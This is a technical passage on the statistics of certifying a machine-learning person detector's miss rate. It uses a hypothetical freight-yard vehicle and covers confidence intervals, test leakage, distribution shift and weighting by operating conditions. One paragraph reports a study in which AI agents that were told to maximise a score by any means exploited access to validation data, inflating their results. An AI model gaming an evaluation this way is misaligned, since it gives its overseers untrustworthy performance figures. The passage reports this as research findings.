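Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, used the same equation to plan tests of software that estimates whether a shopper is under age. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 5% takes about 60 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.2% takes about 1,500. They set the software's age threshold after the test, just high enough to catch every under-age person in the sample, and warned that this could make the result optimistic.

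A yard team could do something similar by lowering the detector's confidence threshold until it finds all 3,000 people. The limit of 3/n still holds if the threshold is the only thing the team adjusts. The true miss rate can exceed p only if none of the 3,000 people came from the lowest-scoring fraction p of all people, which again has probability (1 − p)^n. But one unusual person with a very low score can force the threshold so low that the vehicle repeatedly brakes for shadows.

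### The exact binomial interval

The same reasoning works when there are failures. The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, has two ends. At the upper end, p is so high that 12 or fewer misses would have only a 2.5% chance:

Σ (from i = 0 to 12) C(3000, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(3000 − i) = 0.025

The lower end is the value of p at which 12 or more misses would have a 2.5% chance. Statistical software solves both equations and gives a 95% interval of about 0.21% to 0.70%. Over the vehicle's 16,000 encounters, that means between 33 and 112 missed people. The 95% describes the method, meaning that if many teams used it on their own test sets, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

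A team that needs only an upper limit can put the whole 5% at that end, as the zero-failure rule does, which gives 0.65%. Either way, the test hasn't shown that the detector meets the 0.5% limit. The detector would have had to miss no more than 8 of the 3,000 people for the test to show that. If the true rate is 0.4%, the team would need about 14,000 encounters for an even chance of showing that it is below 0.5%.

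Simpler formulas work badly for rare failures. The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, has zero width when there are no misses. *COIN* (2025), a method for deciding which answers from a language model to accept, offers a choice between the exact upper limit and one based on Hoeffding's inequality. The Hoeffding limit adds √(ln(1/0.05) ÷ 2n) to the measured rate, however low that rate is. For 3,000 encounters it adds 2.2 percentage points, so the detector's upper limit would be 2.6% instead of the exact limit of 0.65%.

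### The size of test that a safety target needs

Suppose the vehicle is allowed to miss a person at most once per million operating hours. At 2 encounters an hour, the allowed probability of a miss is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter, so the test would need 3 ÷ (5 × 10⁻⁷) = 6 million encounters without a miss. One vehicle would take 3 million hours, or about 340 years, to collect them. If it missed one person, the test would need about 9.5 million encounters.

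Butler and Finelli made this argument for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a 10-hour mission, they calculated that 10,000 copies tested in parallel would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. Testing takes less time when the software receives inputs infrequently and each test is quick. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time for a single copy falls from 1.14 million years when the software receives ten inputs a second to about 32 years when it receives one an hour.

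The yard detector is one of these favourable systems, because a computer can replay a recorded encounter quickly. But the team still needs 6 million different encounters, because replaying the same 3,000 gives the same outputs. Someone also has to establish the right answer for each encounter. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels engineers can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

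### Using an upper limit as the rate

Drug-safety analysts use the rule of three to assign frequency categories. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance prescribes it for side effects that never appeared in trials but turned up later. A small trial can put an unobserved side effect in a more frequent category than its true rate warrants. An occurrence rating based on 3/n has the same weakness, because a team that tests less gets a worse rating for the same detector.

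That is tolerable in one worksheet row, but *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such limits. Suppose five components each pass 3,000 separate trials without a failure. Adding their 95% limits of 0.1% each gives 0.5%. But the chance of seeing no failures in all five tests is about e^(−3000 × sum of the five probabilities), so the 95% limit on the sum is only 0.1%.

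*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends starting from what experts already believe about the probability, updating that belief with the test results, and carrying the whole distribution into later calculations. This avoids the compounding, but for a new detector the prior belief may be little more than the developers' optimism. An analyst can instead record the counts (12 misses in 3,000) beside the estimate and the limit, so that whoever builds the fault tree can combine the data properly.

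### A fixed model and independent encounters

All these limits are valid only if the encounters are independent draws from the population that the vehicle will meet in use, which will no longer be true if the yard changes. They also apply only to the detector that was tested, so the 3,000 encounters no longer count once the team retrains it.

Software engineers have tried to make use of test results from earlier versions of a program by fitting a trend across versions. Butler and Finelli examined a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. They extended the trend to the level required for flight software and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear. Such a trend is even less reliable for a network, since retraining can add errors.

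Independence fails when many encounters come from the same recording and share the weather, the light and often the same few workers. The intra-recording correlation measures how much more alike two encounters in one recording are than two from different recordings. It is 0 if sharing a recording makes no difference and 1 if the detector always finds everyone or no one in a recording. With m encounters per recording and correlation ρ,

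effective number of encounters = total ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If the 3,000 encounters come from 100 recordings with 30 encounters each and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 3.9 and the test is equivalent to one with about 770 independent encounters. The upper end of the interval for 12 misses then rises from 0.70% to about 1.15%.

| Recordings × encounters | Correlation | Worth about | Upper limit if there are no misses |
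|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 × 1 | any | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 1,000 × 3 | 0.1 | 2,500 | 0.12% |
| 100 × 30 | 0.1 | 770 | 0.39% |
| 100 × 30 | 1 | 100 | 3.0% |

Many short recordings are therefore much better than a few long ones. The correction is approximate, and a test without misses gives no information about ρ, so the team has to take a value from an earlier model or assume a high one. Assuming too low a value is risky. If the detector misses everyone in 1 recording out of 200, perhaps because of fog, its average miss rate is 0.5%, but a test of 100 recordings has a 61% chance of including no such recording.

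### Test data that the model has already seen

A model can also do well on a test because it trained on nearly the same images. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) found an extreme case in a competition for mapping buildings from above, where 93% of the test images were also in the training set. Some published methods had reproduced the training set's annotation mistakes.

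Leaks between training and test sets are harder to notice in driving data. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) explains that almost identical frames of one sequence can end up in both sets, and so can different recordings of the same streets. The review *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a study of two datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose training and test recordings often revisit the same places. When the researchers separated the sets geographically, the scores of systems that draw road maps from sensor data dropped significantly. Detecting people may depend less on knowing the place, so the effect on the yard detector could be smaller.

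*Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) lists splitting the data by route among the remedies for leakage. The right split depends on the claim. If the vehicle will only work in one yard, the test set may include the same gates as the training set, as long as the recordings come from different days. If the company wants to sell the vehicle to other yards, the test set needs yards that are not in the training set. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) also compares every training image with every test image by perceptual hash, a short code that stays similar when two images look alike.

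Teams that start from a model pretrained on internet images have less control over whether their test images were also in its training data. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) collects developers' own estimates of this overlap for public test sets. The estimates range from under 1% to 21.5%, with the highest for OpenAI's image-and-text model CLIP. The yard's own unpublished recordings avoid this problem.

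### Choosing a model on the test set

Developers who try many versions of a model and keep the one with the best test result are partly selecting for luck. Suppose 30 versions all have a true miss rate of 0.4% and err independently. The best version will typically miss about 6 of 3,000 people, a measured rate of 0.2%. In about 45% of such searches, the upper end of the best version's 95% interval will be below its true rate.

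Real versions share many of their errors, which makes the effect smaller. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports an experiment with 36,000 trained models. It compared choosing the best of 30 training settings on the test set with choosing it on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set raised measured accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on the image benchmark CIFAR-10, and by about 1.0 to 1.6 points on a small language benchmark. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs there was no gain, nearly always because both methods chose the same settings.

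Fregonara and colleagues consider the practice fairly harmless because it hardly changed the ranking of the models. But a worksheet uses the error rate itself. A bias of 0.1 percentage points is small for a model that gets 5% of images wrong, but it is a quarter of the yard detector's miss rate.

If the candidates are fixed before the test, the team can correct for choosing among them by dividing the 5% significance level by the number of candidates. *ShiftGuard* (2026) does this for 315 rules for when to accept an image classifier's answer. Certifying an error rate below 5% then takes 171 error-free cases, instead of 59 for a single rule. For 30 versions of the yard detector, the zero-failure limit becomes ln(30 ÷ 0.05)/n, or about 6.4/n, which is 0.21% for 3,000 encounters.

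The simple correction fails if developers use the results to design the next version. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that with one overall score, the test size needed to track the best of k successive models can grow as slowly as the logarithm of k. With many separate scores, it can grow with the square root of k in the worst case. Safety teams usually look at separate scores, such as misses at dusk, in rain and for crouching people. But the large errors in the paper's language-model benchmark experiments came from deliberate attacks, and the paper does not establish how often ordinary development produces such errors.

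Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested AI agents that develop models on their own. The agents overfitted little under neutral instructions. When they could access the validation data and were told to maximise the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. A company that lets agents improve its detector should therefore keep the final test recordings where the agents cannot read them, and run the test once, on the version it intends to release.

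### What generalisation bounds add

Learning theory offers limits that remain valid even though the developers chose the model by looking at the data. The best-known kind for neural networks is the PAC-Bayes bound. It applies to a randomised model, which draws its weights from a distribution Q around the trained values. The analyst chooses another distribution P before seeing the data. With probability 1 − δ, a common form of the bound says

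true error ≤ training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) ÷ 2n]

KL(Q‖P) measures how far training has moved the weights from P, and n is the number of training examples. With this bound, the developers can train on all their data and still get a guarantee. But even if KL were zero, the bound would add 0.9 percentage points to the training error with 60,000 examples and a δ of 5%, which is more than twice the yard detector's miss rate. Tighter forms of the bound add less when the training error is close to zero, but KL is usually large for a network with millions of weights.

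*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) bounds the error rate of a network with 4.2 million weights that recognises handwritten digits, one of the easiest problems in the field. The classical bound is 946.8%, which is meaningless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The paper's new bound, which does not depend on the number of weights, is 8.78%. The network got 0.82% of 10,000 test images wrong, and the exact binomial interval for that result has an upper limit of about 1.0%. An ordinary test therefore gives a limit more than eight times tighter than the new bound.

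García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, tightened the formulas for these bounds and claim the first bounds below 100% for neural networks on CIFAR-10. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) objects that most bounds are still meaningless for medium-to-large networks or cover only a modified version of the model. The second problem matters in a worksheet because the row describes the detector in the vehicle, not a randomised or compressed version of it. *Bound to Disagree* instead bounds the error of a simpler substitute model and adds a limit on how often the substitute disagrees with the original, which takes extra data. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) credits Than and Phan (2025) with meaningful bounds for unmodified networks, which they obtained by dividing up the data in advance.

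These bounds are most useful when labelled data are too scarce to set some aside for testing. The yard team has 3,000 encounters to test on, and a limit of 8.78% is 22 times the miss rate it measured.

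## Judging whether a test-set rate holds after the data change

The yard detector's miss rate of 0.4% applies to encounters like the 3,000 in its test. Suppose the company recorded those encounters between May and September, and it is now November. The sun sets before the late shift ends, the workers wear hoods, and a new customer's trailers have life-size pictures of people on their sides. Nobody has retrained the detector, but its inputs now differ from the test data, a change called distribution shift. The team has to decide whether 0.4% can stay in the worksheet.

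### Three kinds of change

In covariate shift, some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, more people cross the yard at dusk in November, but braking is still the right response to an image of someone in the path at dusk.

Label shift changes how common the classes are, but not what the members of each class look like. If the operator opens a footpath through the yard, 20% of clips might show a person in the path instead of 10%.

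In concept shift, the relation between the input and the correct output changes. Suppose a forklift knocks the camera a few degrees to one side. A person who appears at the left edge of the image would previously have been outside the vehicle's path but may now be inside it, so the same image may need a different answer.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* when an analyst can correct an error rate without new labels. Under covariate shift, the analyst weights each tested example by how much more common such inputs have become (the next section does this for known operating conditions). This works only if the old test contained every kind of input that now occurs, because untested inputs have no results to weight. Under label shift, the analyst weights each class by its new frequency, estimated with the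 help of the model's outputs, but the miss rate needs no correction because it concerns only clips with a person in them. Under concept shift, the analyst needs new labels.

Unlabelled recordings don't show which kind of shift has happened, so no method of estimating the new accuracy from them can work for every shift. Garg and colleagues prove that, for an arbitrary classifier, old labelled data and new unlabelled data determine the new accuracy only if assumptions about the shift leave a single possible relation between the new inputs and their correct labels.

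The yard clips show why. In the earlier example, 1,000 of 10,000 clips contained a person. Suppose the detector missed 4 of these people and raised 36 false alarms, so that it reported a person in 10.3% of clips. In November it reports one in 20% of clips, which has at least three possible explanations:

- More people walk through the yard, and they look as they did before. The miss rate is still 0.4%.
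- Scenes in which the detector reports a person have become more common, and the same share of them contain one. The miss rate is then about 0.2%.
- The extra reports come from the pictures on the trailers. The miss rate could be anything, because these reports contain no information about the people the detector fails to see.

### How far error rates have moved

In the best-known measurement, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by returning to the original image sources and repeating the original selection and labelling as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on 10,000 new ImageNet images and by 3 to 15 points on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images. Chance could explain about 1 point of these drops. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and on both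 benchmarks the more accurate models tended to lose less, so Recht and colleagues attributed the drops to slightly harder images rather than to models being tuned to the old test sets.

For a failure rate, the ratio of the new rate to the old matters more than the difference in percentage points. The best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell by only 2.9 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. The best ImageNet model's error rate rose by a factor of 1.6, from 17.1% to 27.8%.

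*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why the new ImageNet images were harder. Recht and colleagues had matched old and new images by the share of annotators who accepted each label. Only about ten annotators judged each image, so the share depended partly on chance. The new images came from an unfiltered pool with many doubtful ones, and some of these passed because they happened to get lenient annotators. When Engstrom and colleagues showed every image to 40 people, the average share was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this bias left only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained.

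This correction implies that the models caused little of the change in error rate, but it should still worry a safety analyst. Careful researchers tried to reproduce a test set, and a selection flaw they did not notice moved the error rate by about 8 points. Two recording campaigns in the same yard, under the same written instructions, could differ in a similar way.

*WILDS* (2020) collects datasets with shifts that arise in practice. In one, a model learns to identify animals in images from more than 200 wildlife cameras and is tested on cameras it has never seen. In another, the training images of tumour tissue come from different hospitals than the test images. The benchmark includes datasets chosen for their large drops in performance, so it shows that such drops can happen rather than how often they do. Its scoring is a good example for a worksheet to follow, because several of the datasets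 count only the worst group, such as the world region where a model for satellite images does worst.

Newer models do better on the rebuilt ImageNet set, but the ratio of their error rate there to their error rate on the original images has hardly improved. *DINOv3* (2025) reports results for an image model trained on unlabeled pictures, with a simple classifier on top. The model's accuracy is 88.4% on the original ImageNet validation images, 81.4% on the rebuilt set and 79.0% on ObjectNet, which contains deliberately difficult pictures. The formula that Recht and colleagues fitted to older models predicts 77.9% on the rebuilt set, so this model beats the prediction. But its error rate still rises from 11.6% on the original images to 18.6% on the rebuilt set, again by a factor of 1.6.

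Weather and darkness cause larger changes in road perception. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes from one driving dataset and tested them on fog, rain, snow and night scenes from another. Mean average precision across all classes fell by 16% to 24% in snow, 19% to 35% in rain and 50% to 63% at night. The second dataset also differs from the first in its cameras, places and labelling, and the experiment included no clear scenes from it, so weather and darkness may not explain the whole drop.

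Average precision covers all possible confidence thresholds, but a vehicle runs with only one. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, therefore set a detector's threshold on clear days so that it would miss at most 20% of objects. At night, the same threshold missed 28% to 36%. Lower thresholds brought the misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, enough to keep a yard vehicle from ever moving.

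Changes can also interact. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, tested models that steer a simulated car. Moving from rural to urban roads or from day to night reduced performance by about 31% each, and moderate rain reduced it by about 7%. Some changes partly offset each other when combined, but changing season and time of day together was especially harmful. The yard team therefore can't estimate the combined effect of dusk and snow by testing each separately and adding the losses.

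A supplier's miss rate from general road data is also a weak basis for estimating the rate in the freight yard, because the yard is a narrow, specific setting. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) found the largest performance drops when detectors moved from varied datasets to such settings, even after accounting for differences in how the datasets name their classes.

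None of these ratios can be used as a correction factor, because they come from other models and tasks, most with error rates far higher than 0.4%.

### Why the average can hold while misses grow

One of the detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested, Faster R-CNN, appeared to improve in fog:

| Class | Objects in the fog test | Average precision, clear | Average precision, fog |
|---|---|---|---|
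| Car | 2,134 | 0.756 | 0.760 |
| Bus | 23 | 0.508 | 0.582 |
| Truck | 401 | 0.479 | 0.609 |
| Person | 238 | 0.495 | 0.448 |
| Mean of the four classes | | 0.559 | 0.600 |

The mean rose because it weights each class equally, so 23 buses count as much as 238 people. But the share of people the detector missed rose from 41% to 47%. The other four detectors also did worse on people in fog, with average precision falling by 10% to 13%, although their means across classes rose or stayed within 3% of the clear-weather value.

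A detector can also miss people and still have high accuracy, as with the tumour scans earlier, especially when few people are in the yard. If only 1% of clips showed a person, a detector that never reported anybody would be 99% accurate.

Standard scores may also leave out the hardest cases. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) explains that researchers usually report the miss rate for pedestrians at least 65% visible. For six detectors, this rate (averaged over several false-alarm levels) was between 9% and 11%, but for less visible pedestrians it was between 47% and 53%. If trailers stand closer together in winter and hide more people, the usual score will not change.

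Even the right measure can stay constant while the failures behind it change. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, compare a model's answers to the same images before and after a disturbance:

fall in accuracy = share of answers that became wrong − share that became right

Suppose volunteers repeat 1,000 of the summer encounters at dusk. The detector misses 4 people it found in summer and finds the 4 it missed. The miss rate is 0.4% both times, but the team has discovered a new cause of failure, which needs its own row.

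### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labelling winter recordings takes weeks, so a team may want to estimate the new error rate from unlabelled ones. The simplest method averages the classifier's confidence, which for each image is the highest probability it gives to any class. If the average on the new images is 97%, the estimated error rate is 3%.

Analysts can estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its average confidence on that data. Neural networks are often overconfident, so analysts first rescale the model's raw scores until its average confidence matches its accuracy on the old labelled data. The two may still differ on the new data. A variant estimates the new error rate by adding the drop in average confidence to the old error rate.

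Garg and colleagues use a threshold instead. In the yard, their method would work like this:

1. Count the detector's errors on the old labelled clips, say 40 in 10,000.
2. Find the confidence score below which exactly 40 of the old clips fall. They need not be the 40 clips that the detector got wrong.
3. Run the detector on 10,000 new clips and count how many fall below that score. If there are 90, the estimated error rate is 0.9%.

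A third approach compares models with one another. In the simplest version, developers train two models on the same data with different random starting points and use the share of new images on which the models disagree as the error rate.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses this idea more elaborately. When researchers plot many models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on old data, the points often lie close to a straight line. The paper reports that when they do, the agreement between pairs of models follows nearly the same line. An analyst can draw the agreement line without labeling the new data, then use it to estimate a model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the old. For example, if the line has a slope of 1.1 and an intercept of −15 points, a model with 95% accuracy on the old data should have 1.1 × 95 − 15 = 89.5% on the new data.

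If the pairs don't fall on a line, the analyst knows not to use the method. The paper does not claim the pattern always holds. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to large pretrained models.

Garg and colleagues compared most of these methods by how far, on average, their estimates were from the true accuracy. The figures below are in percentage points and were calculated after rescaling the confidences.

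| Method | Natural ImageNet shift | Satellite images, new years and regions | Reviews by new customers | Objects of unfamiliar subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 6.0 | 12.8 | 2.4 | 29.9 |
| Old error plus fall in confidence | 5.8 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 29.3 |
| Disagreement of two models | 6.2 | 5.7 | 17.9 | 29.6 |
| Fitted threshold | 0.8 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 18.3 |

The fitted threshold did best in all four columns, but it was still off by 18 points when familiar classes contained subtypes that the model had never seen. Workers in winter hoods could be a mild example of such a subtype. Even the smallest error in the table, 0.8 points, is twice the yard detector's miss rate.

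Later work has not shown any one method to be clearly best. In *ALSA* (2025), one version of a new method was off by 0.6 points on a rebuilt version of CIFAR-10, while the fitted threshold was off by 4.6. But on artificially corrupted images, the new method was off by 5.1 points and the threshold by 2.3.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that such methods are weak because all their evidence comes from the model under test, and that evidence becomes less reliable as the data shift. It adds a second, more general model as a guide, which should help as long as the second model doesn't fail on the same inputs.

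A safety analyst mainly needs to avoid estimates that are too favourable, so a small average error is also not enough. *ODD* (2025) measures the share of estimates that do not exceed the true accuracy. Its method's estimates were closer to the true accuracy on average than those of the earlier method it builds on, but they were too high more often.

Most of these methods estimate only overall accuracy. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) adjust the confidences separately for each class, so they can also estimate the share of real cases that a model finds. Across six tasks, they report estimation errors 43% smaller than those of earlier methods for real-world classification and more than 50% smaller for outlining objects in images. But the adjustment still comes from the old labelled data, so it can fail in the same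 way when the new data differ too much.

Detectors add another problem, because they give no confidence score to a person they miss. For YOLO11m, another detector in the tests by Mahin and colleagues, the gap between confidence and correctness was slightly smaller at night than on clear days (0.014 against 0.021), but the share of people it found fell from 55% to 36%. The confidence scores for the boxes it drew were as reliable as before, and they did not reveal the people it had missed.

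### When to keep, widen, restrict or withdraw the rate

An error rate estimated without labels is useful only as a warning. If it rises, the team should collect labels at once. A flat estimate provides very little information and doesn't justify keeping the old figure.

The team should start at the top of the following table and stop at the first row that applies.

| What the team knows | Decision | Entry in the worksheet |
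|---|---|---|
| The relation between image and right answer has changed, or new labelled data show a clearly higher rate | Withdraw | "Unknown", or a new rate from the new data alone |
| Some conditions are untested or clearly worse, and the vehicle can reliably avoid them | Restrict | The old rate, for the remaining conditions only |
| Conditions are new and unavoidable, and a small labelled sample shows no clear rise | Widen | The upper limit from the new sample |
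| Conditions are new and unavoidable, and there are no labelled data | Withdraw | "Unknown" |
| Only the frequencies of well-tested conditions or classes have changed | Keep | The old rate for each condition, with new weights |

The knocked camera belongs in the first row. Until someone has realigned the camera and checked it, the team has no miss rate, however good the summer test was. The AIAG-VDA monitoring supplement assigns a rating of 10 to an unknown frequency. An analyst who needs a probability for a fault tree can enter 1, which assumes the detector always misses.

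A restriction works only if the vehicle can detect when it applies. A clock is enough to keep the vehicle parked after sunset. Fog is harder to detect, and Taylor and colleagues could not reliably distinguish it from other weather conditions using camera images alone. The yard would need a visibility sensor or a person with the authority to stop the vehicle.

Suppose the operator needs the late shift, so the team labels 300 winter encounters from many different days. If the miss rate is still 0.4%, the chance of 5 or more misses is below 1%, so 5 misses would be good grounds for withdrawing the old figure. A single miss would not suggest a rise, but the 95% upper limit on the winter miss rate would be about 1.6%. The team should enter this limit for the winter months, which means up to one missed person every 31 operating hours instead of one every 125. To get back to the old limit, the team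 would need about as many winter encounters as the original test had.

If volunteers restage old encounters to provide such data, the team can choose the most revealing ones first. Wei and colleagues applied artificial corruptions such as blur to images that a classifier had got right, and ranked the images by how much probability the classifier still gave to the correct class. They then tested it on photographs of the same images shown on a screen or printed. The 20% of images ranked riskiest accounted for 67% of the failures in the mild screen tests and 45% in the mild print tests. A sample chosen this way is good for finding new causes but overstates the miss rate, so the 300 encounters used to estimate the rate have to be chosen at random.

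In the footpath example, the miss rate stays at 0.4% per encounter, provided the new pedestrians resemble those in the test. But if encounters double to 4 an hour, the hourly failure rate also doubles, from 0.008 to 0.016.

All of these decisions depend on knowing what the original test covered. Beside the 0.4% rate, the team should record the test's months, hours, weather, camera position and site, along with the changes that would invalidate the rate. Otherwise a reviewer reading the worksheet in November can't tell that the rate comes from a summer test.

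## Weighting error rates by operating conditions

The yard team's miss rate of 0.4% is an average over the mix of daylight, darkness and low sun in its summer recordings. If the team sorts the test results by condition, it can recalculate the average for a different mix without recording anything new. It needs an operational profile to do this, which is a description of how often each condition occurs in use.

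Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, used such profiles to allocate development effort to software functions according to how much people use them. In slides about a telephone service, Musa (1999) gives a probability of 0.15 that the next operation is a fax call, and similar figures for different kinds of voice call. A person detector performs the same operation every time, so its profile lists conditions instead:

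overall failure probability = Σ (over conditions c) f_c × p_c

Here f_c is the share of encounters in condition c, and p_c is the failure probability in that condition. The conditions must not overlap and must together cover every encounter.

The table divides the hypothetical detector's 12 misses among three conditions and applies two invented profiles.

| Condition | Misses in the test | Miss rate | Share of test | Summer profile | Winter profile |
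|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 2 of 2,000 | 0.1% | 66.7% | 70% | 30% |
| Night | 4 of 800 | 0.5% | 26.7% | 25% | 50% |
| Low sun | 6 of 200 | 3% | 6.7% | 5% | 20% |
| All encounters | 12 of 3,000 | | 0.4% | 0.345% | 0.88% |

The weighted miss rate in summer is 0.70 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 3% = 0.345%. In winter it is 0.30 × 0.1% + 0.50 × 0.5% + 0.20 × 3% = 0.88%. At 2 encounters an hour, the detector misses a person about every 145 hours in summer and every 57 hours in winter. This assumes that people in each condition look the same in both seasons, so it would not hold if people wore hoods in winter.

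The team can get the same result by weighting single test cases. Each encounter receives an importance weight, which is its condition's share in use divided by its share in the test. For winter, the weights are 0.45 for day, 1.875 for night and 3 for low sun:

(2 × 0.45 + 4 × 1.875 + 6 × 3) ÷ 3,000 = 0.88%

Importance weights are more useful when a condition varies continuously. The team could weight an encounter with the sun 8 degrees above the horizon differently from one with the sun at 12 degrees. But it would have to estimate how common each sun height is in the test and in use, and a few encounters with very large weights could determine the result.

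### How much six misses can support

Low sun accounts for 0.6 of the 0.88 percentage points in the winter miss rate, and that contribution is based on six missed people in 200 encounters. The exact 95% interval for the low-sun miss rate is 1.1% to 6.4%, so even if the day and night rates are exactly right, the winter rate could be anywhere from 0.50% to 1.56%.

The uncertainty of the weighted rate follows from

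variance ≈ Σ f_c² × p_c × (1 − p_c) ÷ n_c

where n_c is the number of test encounters in condition c. The square root is the standard error, which is 0.10 percentage points for the summer profile and 0.27 for winter. Low sun contributes 78% of the winter variance.

If the same 3,000 encounters had been split into about 360 by day, 1,340 at night and 1,300 in low sun, the winter standard error would have been only 0.14 points. Testing a rare condition more often than it arises does not distort the weighted rate, because the formula weights each condition by its share of the profile, not its share of the test. But the unweighted average of such a test would be about 1.5%, which is not the error rate for either season.

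A rare condition can account for most of a safety bound even if the detector performs no worse in it. In the stopped-car study described earlier, Salay and colleagues separated crowded scenes, about 3.5% of the data, from all others. The detector missed the car ahead in 4.5% of 67 crowded frames and 5.2% of 1,479 other frames. Because there were so few crowded frames, the upper limit on their miss rate was 11.0%, compared with 6.7% for the rest. After the researchers accounted for repeated misses and weighted the two conditions by frequency, crowded scenes made up 89% of the bound. A larger sample of crowded frames might have lowered the bound considerably without any change to the detector.

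Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, applied condition weighting to a detector on BDD100K, a large driving dataset. The detector found 65% of people overall and 65% on clear days, but 58% on rainy nights and only 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. The overall figure barely reflected this last result. With only 22 cases, the estimated detection rate also depended on the analyst's starting assumption, and was 28% with an optimistic one and 22% with a pessimistic one.

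Herd and colleagues report about 21 times as much uncertainty for the weighted average as for the unweighted one, and call the unweighted figure potentially overconfident. This part of their argument is weaker, because they took the condition frequencies from the same images as the detection rates. The two averages are therefore arithmetically identical and have the same sampling error. The extra uncertainty makes sense only as an allowance for not knowing how often each condition will occur in use.

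All these calculations also treat the encounters as independent, but the 200 low-sun encounters may come from only a few sunny afternoons. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, examined this problem for laser-based car detectors. They set limits on the average share of false detections and tested whether a filter chosen in one condition would meet those limits in another. For a limit of 1%, the final test alone needs at least 368 independent recordings in each condition, none with a false detection. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, of which 24 are in daytime rain. When Patel and Jung counted recordings instead of single frames, they could not show for any condition that the detectors met the 1% limit.

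If nobody knows the profile, the team can use the error rate in the worst condition as an upper limit, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest component. For the yard detector, this gives an estimate of 3%, or 6.4% using the upper end of the interval. Patel and Jung point out that this works only if the cases within each condition resemble those in use.

### Finding the frequencies

Weather services publish records of rain, fog and sunshine. Salay and colleagues suggest using vehicle sales statistics to estimate how common different car colours and shapes are. For low sun, the yard team can calculate the sun's position for every hour of the year, use a map to find which paths face it and which buildings shade them, and use weather records to exclude cloudy days. The team can use vehicle logs to find when and where people cross. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road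 Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) takes a similar approach to public roads, using data from production cars.

Weather records give conditions by the hour, so the team has to convert hours to shares of encounters. If a shift change brings 10 of the day's 48 pedestrians through the yard during its one hour of low sun, low sun accounts for 21% of encounters but only 4% of hours. Each percentage point of encounters that moves from day to low sun adds 0.029 percentage points to the overall miss rate, so entering 4% instead of 21% would understate that rate by about half a percentage point.

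Labellers can also assign encounters in a log to the wrong condition. If they label 100 daytime encounters that had no misses as low sun, the low-sun miss rate falls from 3% to 2% (6 in 300), and the winter figure falls from 0.88% to about 0.68%. Herd and colleagues simulated this mistake by moving clear-day results into worse conditions. Even a small transfer made the foggy dawn estimate, which was based on 22 cases, too favourable.

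### Correlated and missing conditions

Teams often have separate frequencies for weather and light but need the frequency of each combination. Suppose 20% of encounters take place in rain and 30% in darkness. Multiplying the two gives 6% for rain in darkness, which is right only if rain is equally common by day and by night. If the true share is 12% and the detector misses 5% of people in those conditions, they add 0.6 percentage points to the overall miss rate, rather than the 0.3 points calculated from the 6% share.

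Correlated conditions can also make it hard to tell which one causes the failures. When Patel and Jung moved a filter from clear weather to rain, the average share of false detections rose from 9% to 17%. But the rainy recordings also came from different places with different traffic, and the dataset's rain label didn't distinguish falling rain from a wet road.

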